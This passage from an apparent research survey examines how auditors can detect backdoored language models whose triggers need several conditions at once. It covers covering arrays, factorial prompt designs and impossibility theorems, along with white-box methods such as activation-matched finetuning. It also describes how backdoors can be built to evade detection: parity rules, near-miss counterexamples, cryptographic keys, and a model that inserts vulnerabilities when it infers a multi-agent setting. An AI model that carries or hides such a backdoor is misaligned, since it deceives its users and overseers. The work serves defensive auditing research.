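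Angluin and Chen show in *Learning a Hidden Graph Using O(log N) Queries per Edge* that the number of tests needed to find hidden pairs of triggers grows roughly in proportion to the number of pairs multiplied by the logarithm of the number of candidates. *A Fast Hierarchical Splitting Approach for Non-Adaptive Learning of Random Hypergraphs* (2026) extends a splitting method to hidden triples when the tester has to send every test in one batch.

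A clean model's own conditional behaviours are a bigger obstacle. If one pair of candidates in a thousand draws the behaviour from a clean model, the full prompt will draw it from every model, and the auditor can't use the result to tell clean models from backdoored ones. A random group of 45 candidates contains about one such pair on average, so the auditor has to use groups of about that size or smaller. Angluin and Chen identify the same difficulty in the abstract problem, where small hyperedges can hide a large one. A prompt big enough to contain the large set will probably contain a small one too.

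### Conditions with many values

A user has only one age and a conversation has only one date, so a prompt can't meet every condition on a realistic list. The usual solution is to group mutually exclusive conditions into factors and give each prompt one value for each factor. For example, one factor might be the user's job, with ten jobs as its values. Twenty factors with ten values each contain 200 candidate conditions and allow 10²⁰ prompts.

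A three-condition trigger needs particular values for three of the factors. There are 1,140 ways to choose three factors from 20 and 1,000 ways to choose their values, for a total of 1.14 million three-way settings. Every prompt has a value for all 20 factors, so it covers 1,140 of these settings. If the auditor picks each value at random, the chance that a prompt contains a given setting is one in 1,000. To have a 95% chance of catching a given three-way trigger, the auditor needs 2,995 random prompts if the firing rate is 100%, and 4,279 if it is 70%.

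For a trigger of order k and factors with v values each, the probability of a hit is

p = r/vᵏ, so n ≈ 3vᵏ/r.

The number of factors does not appear in this formula. Going from 20 factors to 200 raises the number of three-way settings from 1.14 million to 1.3 billion, but the auditor needs no more prompts, because each one covers many more settings. Doubling the number of values in each factor, however, multiplies the number of prompts needed for a three-condition trigger by eight.

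In the worst case, combining conditions in one prompt does not reduce the number of prompts needed. Suppose the trigger requires a specific user role and a specific topic, and the auditor has 250 candidates for each. A prompt with one role and one topic tests only one of the 62,500 pairs, however many other details it contains. Asking about ten topics in each prompt would reduce the number of prompts to 6,250. The same approach does not work for roles, because a user cannot plausibly claim ten of them.

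### Covering arrays

Random prompts give every trigger of a given order the same chance of detection, but they leave some combinations of settings untested. A covering array includes every combination of a chosen number of settings, k. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010), in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, define it as a table with one row for each test and one column for each factor, in which any k columns together contain every combination of k values at least once. In one of their examples, 13 tests cover every three-way combination of ten on/off settings, whereas testing every combination of all ten would take 1,024.

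Any k factors with v values each have vᵏ possible combinations, and one prompt can contain only one of them. A covering array therefore needs at least vᵏ rows, or 1,000 for three-way combinations with ten values per factor. Real arrays are larger because the same rows must cover all the combinations for every choice of k factors. Their size grows in proportion to vᵏ times the logarithm of the number of factors.

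Kuhn and colleagues built arrays with ACTS, a free tool from NIST, and compared them with random tests. For three-way settings of 20 factors with ten values each, the figures are:

| Aim | Prompts |
|---|---|
| Catch one unknown trigger with 95% probability, using random prompts | 2,995 |
| Cover every setting, theoretical minimum | 1,000 |
| Cover every setting, using the ACTS array | 3,463 |
| Cover every setting, using random prompts | 14,001 |

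The first row assumes a firing rate of 100%. Catching one trigger takes far fewer random prompts than covering every setting, because only the attacker's setting has to come up. A batch of 3,463 random prompts covers 96.85% of the settings, and covering the last 3% or so takes about 10,500 more.

An array's guarantee is also weaker when the firing rate is below 100%. At 70%, the array misses a trigger 30% of the time if the trigger's setting appears in only one row. Running the whole array three times raises the minimum power to 97.3% but takes 10,389 prompts, whereas 4,279 random prompts give 95% power. Random prompts are usually better for a language model whose answers to the same prompt vary between runs.

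Random tests are safer when the auditor underestimates how many conditions the trigger needs. An array designed for pairs also covers many larger combinations by chance, but a compact array may cover fewer of them than the same number of random tests. In one comparison by Kuhn and colleagues, a pairwise array covered 75.8% of three-way combinations, 42.9% of four-way combinations and 21.7% of five-way combinations, while the same number of random tests covered 73.5%, 49.9% and 30.6%.

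### How random prompts bring back the signal from one condition

Random prompts can also show which conditions are in the trigger, without a second search. Suppose the auditor has 1,000 compatible conditions and includes each one in a random half of the prompts. Let A be one of the k conditions in the trigger. When A is present, the other k − 1 conditions are all present with probability 1/2^(k−1), so the hit rate is r/2^(k−1), compared with zero when A is absent. A condition that is not in the trigger does not affect the hit rate.

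A single-condition test on ordinary prompts lacks this signal because the other conditions are rare or missing. Random inclusion raises their background frequency, q, to 50%. Statisticians call a design that varies many factors together a factorial design. Its advantage is that each prompt serves as a test of all 1,000 conditions at once. With r = 0.7 and a baseline rate of zero, the results are:

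| Order of the trigger | Hit rate when A is present | Prompts for a 95% chance of at least one hit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35% | 16 |
| 3 | 17.5% | 33 |
| 5 | 4.4% | 136 |
| 10 | 0.14% | 4,381 |

Each hit rules out the harmless candidates that were not in the prompt, which are about half of those remaining. After 15 hits, there is a 97% chance that only the true conditions are left. When the backdoor needs two conditions, collecting 15 hits takes about 86 prompts on average.

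If the trigger has many conditions, including only half of the candidates in each prompt is inefficient. For a ten-condition trigger, it is better to include each candidate ten times out of eleven, and about 400 prompts will then identify all ten conditions with 95% probability. But a lower share helps detect rules that require a condition to be absent. Suppose the rule is "A and B, and the user does not mention Portugal". A prompt with every candidate mentions Portugal, so it never satisfies the rule. A prompt with a random half of the candidates satisfies it one time in eight, and the auditor will also see that hits occur only when Portugal is missing.

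### Parity

The signal disappears if the backdoor uses a parity rule, firing only when an odd number of its conditions hold. With two conditions, the hit rate is r/2 whether or not a prompt contains A, because adding A switches the behaviour off as often as on.

With k conditions, the same cancellation hides the effect of any group of fewer than k, so the auditor has to examine all k together. For k = 3 and a list of 1,000 candidates, that again means 166 million triples. Checking them takes less work here, because the auditor can compare them in answers already collected instead of sending new prompts for each.

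Alpay and Sarıoglu used simulated lotteries to show that tests of single numbers and tests of pairs can both miss structure in the draws. In a lottery that draws six numbers from 90, they rigged 4% of the draws to take one number from each of six equal bands. After 5,000 draws, the single-number and pair tests each flagged the lottery about 5% of the time, which was the false-positive rate. A test that used the sorted positions of all six numbers flagged it 65.1% of the time.

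An auditor can easily flag a model with a parity rule, even without knowing which conditions trigger the behaviour. Half of random prompts satisfy the rule, so seven prompts are enough for a 95% chance of a hit at r = 0.7. The trigger is also much easier to find if the auditor can choose new prompts after seeing the answers, because changing one condition while keeping the others fixed always switches the rule on or off if that condition belongs to it. However, the full prompt misses any parity rule with an even number of conditions.

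### Crowded prompts and incomplete lists

The calculations for compatible conditions assume that a trigger fires just as often when the prompt contains hundreds of other details. Experiments give reasons to doubt this. In the "James Bond" model, putting twenty words between the two names roughly halved the rate of wrong labels. The LLaMA-7B backdoor that Huang and colleagues trained needed each of its two trigger words in its own part of the prompt, so listing both in the same part would not have triggered it.

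The loss from crowding determines how many conditions an auditor should combine. Suppose each extra condition reduces the firing rate by 5%, so that a prompt with m random candidates from a list of 1,000 catches a given pair with probability

p = 0.7 × 0.95^(m−2) × m(m − 1) / (1,000 × 999).

The last factor is the chance that both trigger conditions are in the prompt. It rises as the auditor adds candidates, while the firing rate falls. The best compromise is 39 candidates per prompt, which requires about 19,200 prompts for 95% power. If each extra condition reduces the firing rate by 20%, the best number is nine and the auditor needs about 283,000 prompts. Both figures are well below the 1.5 million prompts needed for separate tests. The true reduction per condition is unknown for a model under audit, but researchers could measure it on model organisms.

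A message that mentions hundreds of unrelated facts also looks like a test, so a backdoor that requires signs of real use may not fire. Such messages could confuse a clean model and raise the baseline rate, so the auditor should send the same prompts to a clean model if one is available. An auditor can usually fit a dozen or so conditions into a message that a real user might send.

No design can complete a trigger if one of its conditions is not on the list and does not appear in the prompts by chance. *M³-Test* (2026), which applies covering arrays to models that answer questions about pictures, notes that an array's guarantee depends on how the auditor divides the list into factors. Suppose a backdoor fires when a nurse employed by the federal government asks about policy. If "federal nurse" is one value of a single factor, the trigger has two conditions, and an array that covers all pairs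 will include it. If profession and employer are separate factors, the trigger has three conditions, and the same kind of array may miss it.

### How many conditions accidental faults need

All of these designs need more prompts as the order of the trigger rises, unless the auditor can safely include every candidate in one prompt, so it would help to know what order to expect. Software testers have studied a similar question by counting the conditions needed to make a program fail. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo examined 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies of other software. The 2010 guide by Kuhn and colleagues combines these results with later ones. The table gives the cumulative share of failures.

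| Conditions needed | Medical devices | Web browser | Web server | NASA system | Network security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 29% | 42% | 68% | 17% |
| 2 or fewer | 97% | 76% | 70% | 93% | 62% |
| 3 or fewer | 99% | 95% | 89% | 98% | 87% |
| 4 or fewer | 100% | 97% | 96% | 100% | 98% |
| 6 or fewer | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

From results like these, NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* concludes that testing all four-way to six-way combinations can be "effectively exhaustive", although this does not guarantee that testers will find every defect. If backdoors followed the same pattern, auditors could feasibly test for them. With 20 factors of ten values and r = 0.7, detecting a six-condition trigger with 95% power takes about 4.3 million random prompts, or 71 minutes at 1,000 prompts a second.

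Kuhn and colleagues suggest in the 2010 guide that failures may involve few conditions because few decisions in a program depend on many variables. But an attacker can choose how many conditions a backdoor needs, so backdoors do not have to follow the statistics of accidental faults. The data may also understate the number of complex faults, because a failure that needs many conditions is harder to notice and explain. Only 109 of 342 recalls of software-controlled medical devices had enough information for researchers to count the conditions.

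The guide also includes data on TCAS, software in which researchers deliberately planted errors to study testing. Two or fewer conditions accounted for 53% of these failures, and three or fewer for 74%, both lower than in any system in the table. Because the researchers weren't trying to attack anyone, this is only weak evidence about what an attacker would do.

Attackers have reasons to keep the number of conditions low. Each rare condition makes the backdoor activate for fewer of its intended targets, and extra conditions can require more counterexamples in the training data. These drawbacks make a trigger with twenty rare conditions unlikely, but they do not set a fixed limit such as six.

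The software results also don't cover some triggers that language models can have. In the 2004 paper, Kuhn and colleagues warn that combination testing may work less well when failures depend on the order of events. For example, a backdoor might need four conditions in just one of their 24 possible orders, and fire 70% of the time when they appear in that order. An auditor who includes all four in every conversation, in random order, would then need 102 conversations for 95% power.

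Computer chips are a closer comparison because an adversary can plant the fault. A hardware Trojan is a malicious circuit hidden in a chip, and its trigger may require several rarely active signals to be active together. If four independent signals are each active for 1% of random inputs, all four are active together once in 100 million inputs on average. A tester who has the circuit design can look for inputs that activate rare signals more often, without knowing which signals the attacker used. If this raises each signal's frequency to 10% and the signals remain independent, all four are active together 10,000 times as often. Auditors of language models can likewise write more prompts with rare features, but they have no circuit diagram that lists those features.

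### An audit that varied two factors

The 2026 experiment in *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* used a small factorial design to test a model that inserts vulnerabilities when it infers that it is part of a multi-agent system. The model received 18 coding tasks that it had not seen in training. The prompts varied in whether they described a single agent or a multi-agent system, and in whether they promised that a person would review the code. Each condition had 108 trials.

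| Setting described in the prompt | Human review promised | No human review |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0% | 0% |
| Multi-agent system | 97% | About 100% |

Promising review hardly changed the rate, so the trigger has one condition. If it had required both a multi-agent system and the absence of review, the promise would have brought the rate close to zero. In a further test, multi-agent jargon in a single-agent prompt produced no vulnerabilities, so the jargon alone is not the trigger.

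The audit sampled 36 outputs from these settings, which let the auditor name the multi-agent setting as the trigger in 9 of 10 runs, compared with none of 10 on a clean model. The case was easy because it involved one backdoored model, one trigger condition and a behaviour that was almost always fully on or fully off. The researchers had also included the right factor in the sample, so the auditor only had to recognise it.

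A joint trigger would leave such an auditor with fewer examples. If 36 outputs are spread evenly over every combination of two yes-or-no factors, nine of them meet both conditions. With five factors and a trigger that needs all five, only about one output meets every condition.

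## What no black-box audit can guarantee

Every audit design so far depends on assumptions, for example that the auditor's list contains the trigger's conditions. Researchers have proved several limits on what an auditor can do without such assumptions. These proofs also depend on assumptions, which determine whether the limits apply to a real audit.

### Detectors that assume nothing about the attack

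Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues prove in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* that no detector works against every possible backdoor. In their setup, an attacker may replace a share of the training records with poisoned ones, and a standard algorithm then trains the model. The detector receives the model's weights and some clean records, and decides whether an attack took place. Its error is the average of its false-positive rate and its probability of missing a backdoor, so random guessing has an error of 50%.

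The proof assumes the detector can read all the training data and knows exactly how common each record is in clean data, which is more than a real auditor would know. A detector that sees only the weights can't do better, because anyone with the training data could train the model and run that detector on it. A black-box auditor, who sees even less, can't do better either.

Suppose there are a billion possible records, all equally common in clean data. The attacker secretly picks a million of them at random and takes every poisoned record from that million. Clean records fall outside the million 99.9% of the time, so poisoned and clean data are very different. But without a list of the chosen million, a detector can't tell a single poisoned record from a clean one. It can only detect that some records repeat more often than they would in clean data.

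Repeats are rare until the number of records approaches the square root of the number of possible values. This is the birthday problem, in which 23 people are enough for an even chance that two share a birthday. In the example, the detector needs at least about 1,270 training records to reach an average error of 10%. Given the attacker's million values, it would need only 16 records when a tenth of the data is poisoned.

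For realistic data, the minimum number of records is far larger than any training set. At the same error, Pichler and colleagues calculate a minimum of 10⁹⁴² for MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. For texts of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, their formula gives about 10²². If the number of possible records is infinite, then for every detector there is some backdoor it can detect no better than by guessing.

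The exception is data with very few possible records. For Iris, a small table of flower measurements, the minimum is only about 60 records, so the theorem does not rule out detection. A companion result guarantees detection when the training set is large enough relative to the number of possible records. The detector counts how often each record occurs and compares the counts with the clean frequencies. With 100 possible records and a tenth of the data poisoned, 3.8 million training records are enough for an error of 10%. This is little help to someone who has only the finished model, because the detector needs the training data and the exact clean frequencies.

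In the theorem, the attacker chooses a backdoor after the detector is fixed. The theorem therefore shows that every detector misses some backdoor, which is weaker than showing that a single backdoor escapes every detector. In a small demonstration, Pichler and colleagues poisoned about half of 150 training records, tailoring the poisoning to one test. That test gave a p-value of 0.24 and raised no alarm, but a test that measured something else might have raised one.

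An auditor with a list of conditions and a description of what counts as a hit has already assumed something about the attack, so the theorem doesn't apply to that audit. The theorem partly supports the claim by Hughes and colleagues that a defender must know what the attacker wanted the model to do. The defender must assume something, but the assumption could be about the trigger or the data instead of the attacker's goal.

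### Triggers that test prompts rarely contain

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) considers an auditor who must estimate how much harm a model will do in use. Let ε be the probability that a test prompt contains the complete trigger, and δ the probability that a prompt in real use contains it. These can differ greatly. In one of Srivastava's examples, the tests of a self-driving car include very little snow, but one customer drives in snow on nearly every trip.

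Let L be the difference in average harm, on a scale from 0 to 1, between prompts with the trigger and prompts without it. Suppose that the backdoored model behaves exactly like a safe one whenever the trigger is incomplete. If the auditor samples m independent prompts, any method of estimating the harm has an average error of at least

(δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ

for either the safe model or the backdoored one. The reason is that the two models give the same answers until a prompt contains the trigger, and the probability that none of the m prompts does is (1 − ε)ᵐ. In that case the auditor has to give the same estimate for both models, although their true levels of harm differ by at least δL.

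Suppose a fifth of the prompts at a government agency meet all the conditions of the federal-employee trigger, and the backdoor fires on 70% of those prompts. The backdoored model then gives slanted answers to 14% of all prompts, while a safe model gives none. Until a test prompt contains the full trigger, the formula gives a minimum error of 3.5 percentage points. This bound is conservative, because an auditor who can't tell 0% from 14% must be wrong by at least 7 points about one of the models.

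If a trigger has k independent conditions, each present in a fraction q of the test prompts, then ε = qᵏ and the bound becomes (δL/4)(1 − qᵏ)ᵐ. The table uses q = 1%.

| Conditions left to chance | Prompts with the full trigger | Share of the initial bound left after 10,000 prompts | Prompts for a 95% chance of including the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | Almost none | 299 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 37% | 29,956 |
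| 3 | 1 in a million | 99% | 3 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | 99.99% | 300 million |

The bound hardly falls until m × qᵏ approaches 1. With three conditions, an auditor who has tested 10,000 prompts is almost as uncertain as before the audit.

Real audits often face this limit, since it requires only a near-perfect joint trigger and conditions that are rare in the test prompts. As in single-condition tests, auditors can weaken this limit by deliberately setting some conditions, because only the conditions left to chance count towards k.

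Srivastava also gives a bound for an adaptive auditor, who chooses each prompt after reading the earlier answers:

(εL/4)(1 − mε).

The proof here assumes that the trigger has no pattern. Each possible input has the same small chance, ε, of activating the backdoor, and answers to earlier prompts don't help the auditor predict which inputs will. The chance that at least one of m prompts activates it is therefore at most mε, however the auditor chooses them.

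Substituting qᵏ for ε gives (qᵏL/4)(1 − mqᵏ), but this result is not very informative about joint triggers. With two conditions and 1,000 prompts, the bound in the government agency example is 3.2 percentage points for sampled prompts and 0.0016 for adaptive ones. The adaptive bound is about 2,000 times smaller because a trigger with no pattern is as rare in real use as in tests, so missing it does little harm. A joint trigger also has an obvious pattern, since every prompt that meets all of its conditions activates it, so an auditor who guesses the conditions can write as many such prompts as they want.

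The paper is a preprint, and one of its extensions contains a mistake. The extension generalizes the adaptive bound to backdoors whose answers differ only partly from a safe model's, but the formula in the proof gives zero in the case where it should match the original bound. The main results do not depend on this extension.

### Finding the one trigger that works

*What Response Marginals Miss* (Hwang and Seok, 2026) counts the queries an auditor needs to find a working trigger. The auditor knows the triggers of H possible backdoored models and knows that the audited model is one of them, but not which one. Each query tries one candidate trigger.

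Suppose each of H candidate models has a different trigger, and each query tells the auditor only whether the hidden behaviour appeared. Each "no" then rules out one model, so in the worst case the auditor needs H − 1 queries to leave a single candidate. If the triggers are the 499,500 possible pairs from a list of 1,000 conditions, that is 499,499 queries. Accepting a 5% chance of failure reduces the number only to 474,524.

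Auditors usually see more than whether a trigger worked. A classifier returns a label even when the trigger is wrong, and that label may help identify the model. Hwang and Seok constructed two families of models, FAST and SLOW, to show how much such clues can vary in usefulness.

With H = 24, each family has 16 core models and eight auxiliary ones. In both families, certain queries return label 1 for eight of the core models and label 2 for the other eight. In FAST, each of these queries halves the remaining core candidates, so four queries identify the model. In SLOW, the divisions overlap so much that each query after the first separates only one or two models from the rest, and identifying the model takes seven queries in the worst case.

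| Possible models (H) | FAST | SLOW | Yes/no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| 24 | 4 | 7 | 23 |
| 48 | 5 | 15 | 47 |
| General formula, from H = 12 | log₂(2H/3) | H/3 − 1 | H − 1 |

The two families have identical trigger success rates. For each query, the number of models (out of H) that return a given label is also the same in both families. An auditor can't use these statistics to predict how long the search will take, because that depends on which models return which label.

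To check that real networks can behave this way, Hwang and Seok trained 168 image classifiers, one for each possible model in each family at the three sizes in the table. The candidate triggers were small patterns in the corner of a picture. On a fixed test picture, all 6,048 responses matched the theoretical tables, so the query counts apply exactly to these trained networks. In every classifier, exactly one pattern produced the target label on at least 90% of 9,000 other pictures. The experiment shows that such families can exist, but it doesn't show that they are common, because Hwang and Seok trained the networks to reproduce the tables.

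A perfect joint trigger activates the backdoor only when every condition is met, so a language model's answers to incomplete triggers contain no clues about the missing conditions. Reading those answers in full gives the auditor no advantage over learning only whether the backdoor fired. A backdoor that sometimes fires on one condition can provide clues, which is another reason it is easier to find.

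### Why combined prompts escape the bound

The halving search finds a pair among 1,000 compatible conditions in at most 23 tests, far fewer than the bound of 499,499 queries. Both figures assume yes-or-no answers and a backdoor that always fires. The bound is higher because Hwang and Seok allow only one candidate trigger per query, whereas a prompt that meets 500 conditions tests 124,750 pairs at once. If the behaviour doesn't appear, the auditor can rule out all of those pairs.

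This works only if the candidates can appear together. In Hwang and Seok's pictures they can't, because every pattern covers the same corner. They also can't in the earlier example with 250 user roles and 250 topics, because each prompt has only one role and one topic. Finding a perfect joint trigger there takes up to 62,499 prompts. For k such factors with v values each, the worst case is vᵏ − 1 prompts.

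Most realistic lists contain both compatible conditions and conditions that exclude one another. An auditor can therefore avoid much of the testing by combining the compatible ones, but should expect to test the others separately.

### Backdoors protected by cryptography

Some backdoors would remain hidden whatever combination of conditions the auditor tried. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a malicious trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier so that no efficient black-box auditor can find even one input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original. An auditor is efficient if its computing time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. The proof assumes that some digital signatures cannot be forged efficiently, and finding an input that activates the backdoor would amount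 to forging one.

The backdoor is also non-replicable, meaning people who have seen inputs that activate it still can't produce new ones. A recorded attack could show an auditor that the model has a backdoor, but would not help the auditor activate it on other inputs.

A secret key resembles a joint trigger with a huge number of conditions. A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, and combining candidate keys in one prompt doesn't help because each bit can take only one value at a time. Trying every key at 1,000 prompts a second would take about 10²⁸ years.

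The corresponding results for white-box auditors cover fewer kinds of model. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that their backdoors are undetectable from the weights, but only for certain networks with random features or a single hidden layer. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the proofs also need weights from a known random distribution, which defines what a clean model looks like. A pretrained model's weights have no such known distribution.

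Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues extended the white-box result to language models in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024). Their proof uses indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic method of hiding how a program works without changing what it does. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa call this far from practical in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026). They add that even the honest models in the proof must contain obfuscated circuits, so the result does not cover language models as companies build them today. They also note that the backdoor in one of the 2022 white-box constructions gives its owner no real advantage, because an efficient attacker without the key can do better.

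Bogdanov and colleagues prove a stronger result for some deep networks. The first layer must be a fixed random layer that compresses the input, and the later layers can stretch or shrink differences only within limits. The weights of honest and backdoored networks then have nearly the same probability distribution, so no test can reliably tell them apart, even with unlimited computing power. The backdoor is a secret that lets the trainer find very different inputs that produce almost the same output. Honest networks of this kind contain such inputs too, but finding them without the secret is infeasible under standard cryptographic assumptions.

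Srivastava uses a related assumption to construct a case in which every input in real use activates the backdoor, but no efficient black-box auditor can distinguish the model from a safe one. The construction works only if the auditor cannot run the function the model uses to check for the trigger, because an auditor who could run it could easily produce a valid trigger.

All of these backdoors need someone with the secret key to prepare the input. A federal employee who asks about policy has no key, so a backdoor meant for such users has to respond to text they would write anyway, which an auditor can also write. Cryptographic limits on detection matter more when the attacker can supply the input, for example through a web page that an AI agent reads. Because black-box testing can't rule out such a backdoor, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest defences that do not require detection, such as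 proof that the trainer followed the agreed procedure.

### Worst cases and ordinary backdoors

These theorems concern the hardest backdoors their assumptions allow, and many backdoors that researchers have trained are easier to find. Hwang and Seok also ran a practical search on 24 sets of image classifiers, whose planted trigger was a pattern of nine pixels. The search could try any of about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ patterns in an eight-by-eight square, but its limit of 32,768 predictions allowed it to test only 341. A search counted as successful if it returned a pattern that worked at least 90% of the time on new pictures.

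| How the backdoor was trained | Success, yes/no feedback | Success, full labels |
|---|---|---|
| BadNet, without counterexamples | 87% | 89% |
| GRASP, with noise added to the trigger in the counterexamples | 8% | 8% |
| BELT+, with one trigger pixel missing in each counterexample | 0% | 0% |

The search probably succeeded against BadNet because patterns close to the planted one also partly worked, which guided it towards better patterns. The BELT+ counterexamples trained the model to ignore these near misses. If each pixel counts as a condition, BELT+ comes close to a perfect joint trigger of order nine. Hwang and Seok developed the search on the same classifiers, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other models, but the differences between the three rows are large.

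Hughes and colleagues found similar weaknesses in language models with simple backdoors. They tried 12,000 random tokens and a list of suspected triggers on models trained to stop refusing when a trigger was present. In most of the models, the planted trigger was among the more effective strings. But many other tokens also stopped refusals, and in Qwen3-4B the planted trigger ranked near the middle. Backdoor training also changed the models' accuracy on the TruthfulQA benchmark by −7.5 to +10 percentage points. They conclude that it is easy to see that something is odd about these models but hard to recover the trigger.

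An auditor can't rely on an attacker making such mistakes. Hughes and colleagues argue that models with crude backdoors would probably fail ordinary checks and never reach users, so the backdoors that do are likely to be harder to find than the ones in their study. Pichler and colleagues observe that almost all defences have been evaluated only on backdoored models, with no false-positive rate, so published detection results may also be too optimistic.

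However, the perfect joint trigger in the proofs is harder to find than the triggers Lamerton and Roger trained, which sometimes fire when only some of their conditions are met. If a clean model never showed the behaviour, this partial firing would probably expose the backdoor within about 200 conversations. If careful training reduced the partial firing rate to 0.01%, the auditor would need about 30,000 conversations, and Srivastava's bound for sampled prompts would become a good approximation for most audits.

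## Evidence from inside the model

A perfect joint trigger leaves the model's answers unchanged until every condition holds, but it may still change what happens inside the model. To react only when a user both claims a federal post and asks for a policy position, the model has to represent each condition internally before it can combine them. An auditor with white-box access may therefore find a trace of one condition even when the answer is normal. The proof that a single-condition test has no power does not rule this out, because it compares lists of answers.

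Clean models also represent a user's job, because it affects ordinary answers. Most white-box methods therefore compare the suspect model with a clean one to see whether the suspect model handles the condition differently.

Finding one trigger condition greatly shortens the search for the others. A list of 1,000 candidates contains 499,500 pairs, but only 999 of them include the known condition. At three runs per pair, the search takes about 3,000 prompts instead of 1.5 million. If the trigger has three conditions, knowing one leaves 498,501 combinations to test instead of about 166 million.

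In practice, internal evidence is more likely to produce a shortlist than a single certain answer. With a shortlist of ten, the auditor has 9,945 pairs to test if the list includes at least one of the two real conditions, and 45 if it includes both.

### Matching a clean model to the suspect

Haselhorst and colleagues call their method activation-matched finetuning. It has four steps:

1. The auditor picks a public model that is presumably clean, ideally from the same family as the suspect.
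2. The auditor fine-tunes a copy of this model to reproduce the suspect's activations, layer by layer, on several thousand ordinary prompts. This copy is the reference.
3. The auditor runs both models on a separate set of test prompts and measures how much their activations still differ at the last token of each prompt.
4. The auditor ranks the test prompts by this difference and reads the ones at the top.

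Ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the reference model learns how the suspect model handles everyday requests, including the harmless effects of fine-tuning, but not how it handles the trigger. The two models should therefore differ more on prompts that contain or resemble the trigger.

One of the two scores for a prompt x is

s(x) = Σ (1 − cos θₗ),

where θₗ is the angle between the two models' activation vectors at layer l, and the sum runs over the layers. The score is zero if every pair of vectors points the same way. The test set has 518 groups of ten prompts, each about one subject or situation. A group's z-score is

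z = (average score of the group − μ) / σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation for harmless prompts.

The models don't generate any answers during this test, so the auditor need not decide in advance what counts as a hit.

### How the method handled a joint trigger

The federal-employee model was one of those that Haselhorst and colleagues tested. About 5% of its training examples paired the full trigger with the slanted answer. About another 5% were near misses, which paired prompts close to the trigger with ordinary answers. The table uses the score above to compare this model with three other models that they trained.

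| What activates the backdoor | z-score, full trigger | z-score, near misses | Ranking quality | Ranking quality by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obsessive love of Harry Potter | 204.26 | 3.69 | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| Openly racist prompts | 10.38 | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.28 |
| Signs of severe emotional distress | 7.73 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| A federal post and a policy question | 6.98 | 3.69 | 0.62 | 0.31 |

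Ranking quality is 1 if the groups most relevant to the backdoor come first, in the right order. Claude Opus 4.7 judged the relevance of each group.

The joint trigger's z-score of 6.98 was the lowest of the eight backdoored models in the study, though still far above the normal range. Near-miss scores matter more in an audit, because an auditor who doesn't know the trigger will rarely send a prompt that completes it. Near misses for the joint trigger scored more than half as high as the trigger itself, so they were easier to detect than those for two of the other models, which scored within one standard deviation of harmless prompts.

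This fits the idea that the model has to track each condition separately. Another possible explanation is that the near misses in the training data changed how the model processes government jobs and policy questions in general. Harmless fine-tuning on those subjects could leave a similar trace. Haselhorst and colleagues raise this problem for another of their models, which had learned to cheat on coding tasks. Its highest-scoring group contained prompts that disclose how an automated grader works, but almost all of the model's extra training had involved graded tasks.

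The groups near the top of the ranking covered both conditions of the joint trigger. For the policy condition, prompts about education policy scored 3.14 and questions that assume particular political views scored 2.77. For the employment condition, prompts from users who claim to be civil rights lawyers scored 3.01. Elsewhere, Haselhorst and colleagues give different examples from the top of the ranking: discussion of the social safety net and claims to hold a federal position.

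None of the three scores alone would justify flagging the model. If the scores of 518 harmless groups follow a normal distribution, one or two groups will exceed 2.77 by chance. Keeping the chance of any false alarm below 5% requires a cut-off of about 3.73, and all three groups score below that.

The scores are much more useful for choosing what to test next. The top 5% of the ranking contains about 26 groups, which form 325 pairs, compared with 133,903 pairs among all 518. The auditor would still have to try close variants of each group. For example, the trigger requires a federal post, so a civil rights lawyer who asks about education policy might get a normal answer, while a lawyer at the Department of Justice would probably get a slanted one.

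### What the comparison depends on

The method needs a clean reference model, and the signal weakens when that model is only distantly related to the one being tested. When Haselhorst and colleagues used a Llama model as the reference for two of their backdoored Qwen models, ranking quality fell from about 0.74 to 0.40, not far above the 0.28 expected by chance. The z-scores for the full triggers fell from 10.38 to 2.99 and from 7.73 to 3.97. They did not repeat this test with the joint trigger, which had a weaker signal than either of these to begin with.

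The test set also has to contain something close to each condition. Claude wrote most of the 518 groups without knowing that any backdoor existed, but the researchers added a few close to a trigger by hand, reasoning that any large collection of prompts would include them. An auditor whose test set never mentions government work could not expect to find the first condition. This is a milder form of the problem of incomplete candidate lists, since a related group can be enough to reveal a condition.

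Two of the eight models had memorised a meaningless suffix that unlocks harmful answers. The method could not recover it, because arbitrary strings have no related groups. Requests for help with explosives and cyberattacks did rise to the top of the ranking, which suggested that someone had tampered with the models' refusals. However, models that different teams have trained to refuse normally differ somewhat on such requests.

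Every ranking has a top candidate, even for a clean model, so the auditor also needs a rule for when to flag a model. As a control, Haselhorst and colleagues checked each model's ranking against the triggers of all the others. The right trigger always ranked well above chance, while most of the wrong ones did not. This shows the signal is specific to the trigger, but it doesn't give a false-positive rate for whole models. All the suspect models had between seven and nine billion parameters, so the results may not hold for much larger ones.

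### Training data that leaks from the model

A model can also reveal a trigger by repeating its training data. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe the Microsoft scanner, which relies on this. The scanner needs the model files but no clean reference and no further training. It works as follows:

1. It gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message, and lets it continue. It does this with 510 different sampling settings. Backdoored models often respond with poisoned training examples, trigger included.
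2. It searches these outputs for strings that recur.
3. It cuts the recurring strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens, puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts, and keeps the ten candidates that most resemble a trigger.
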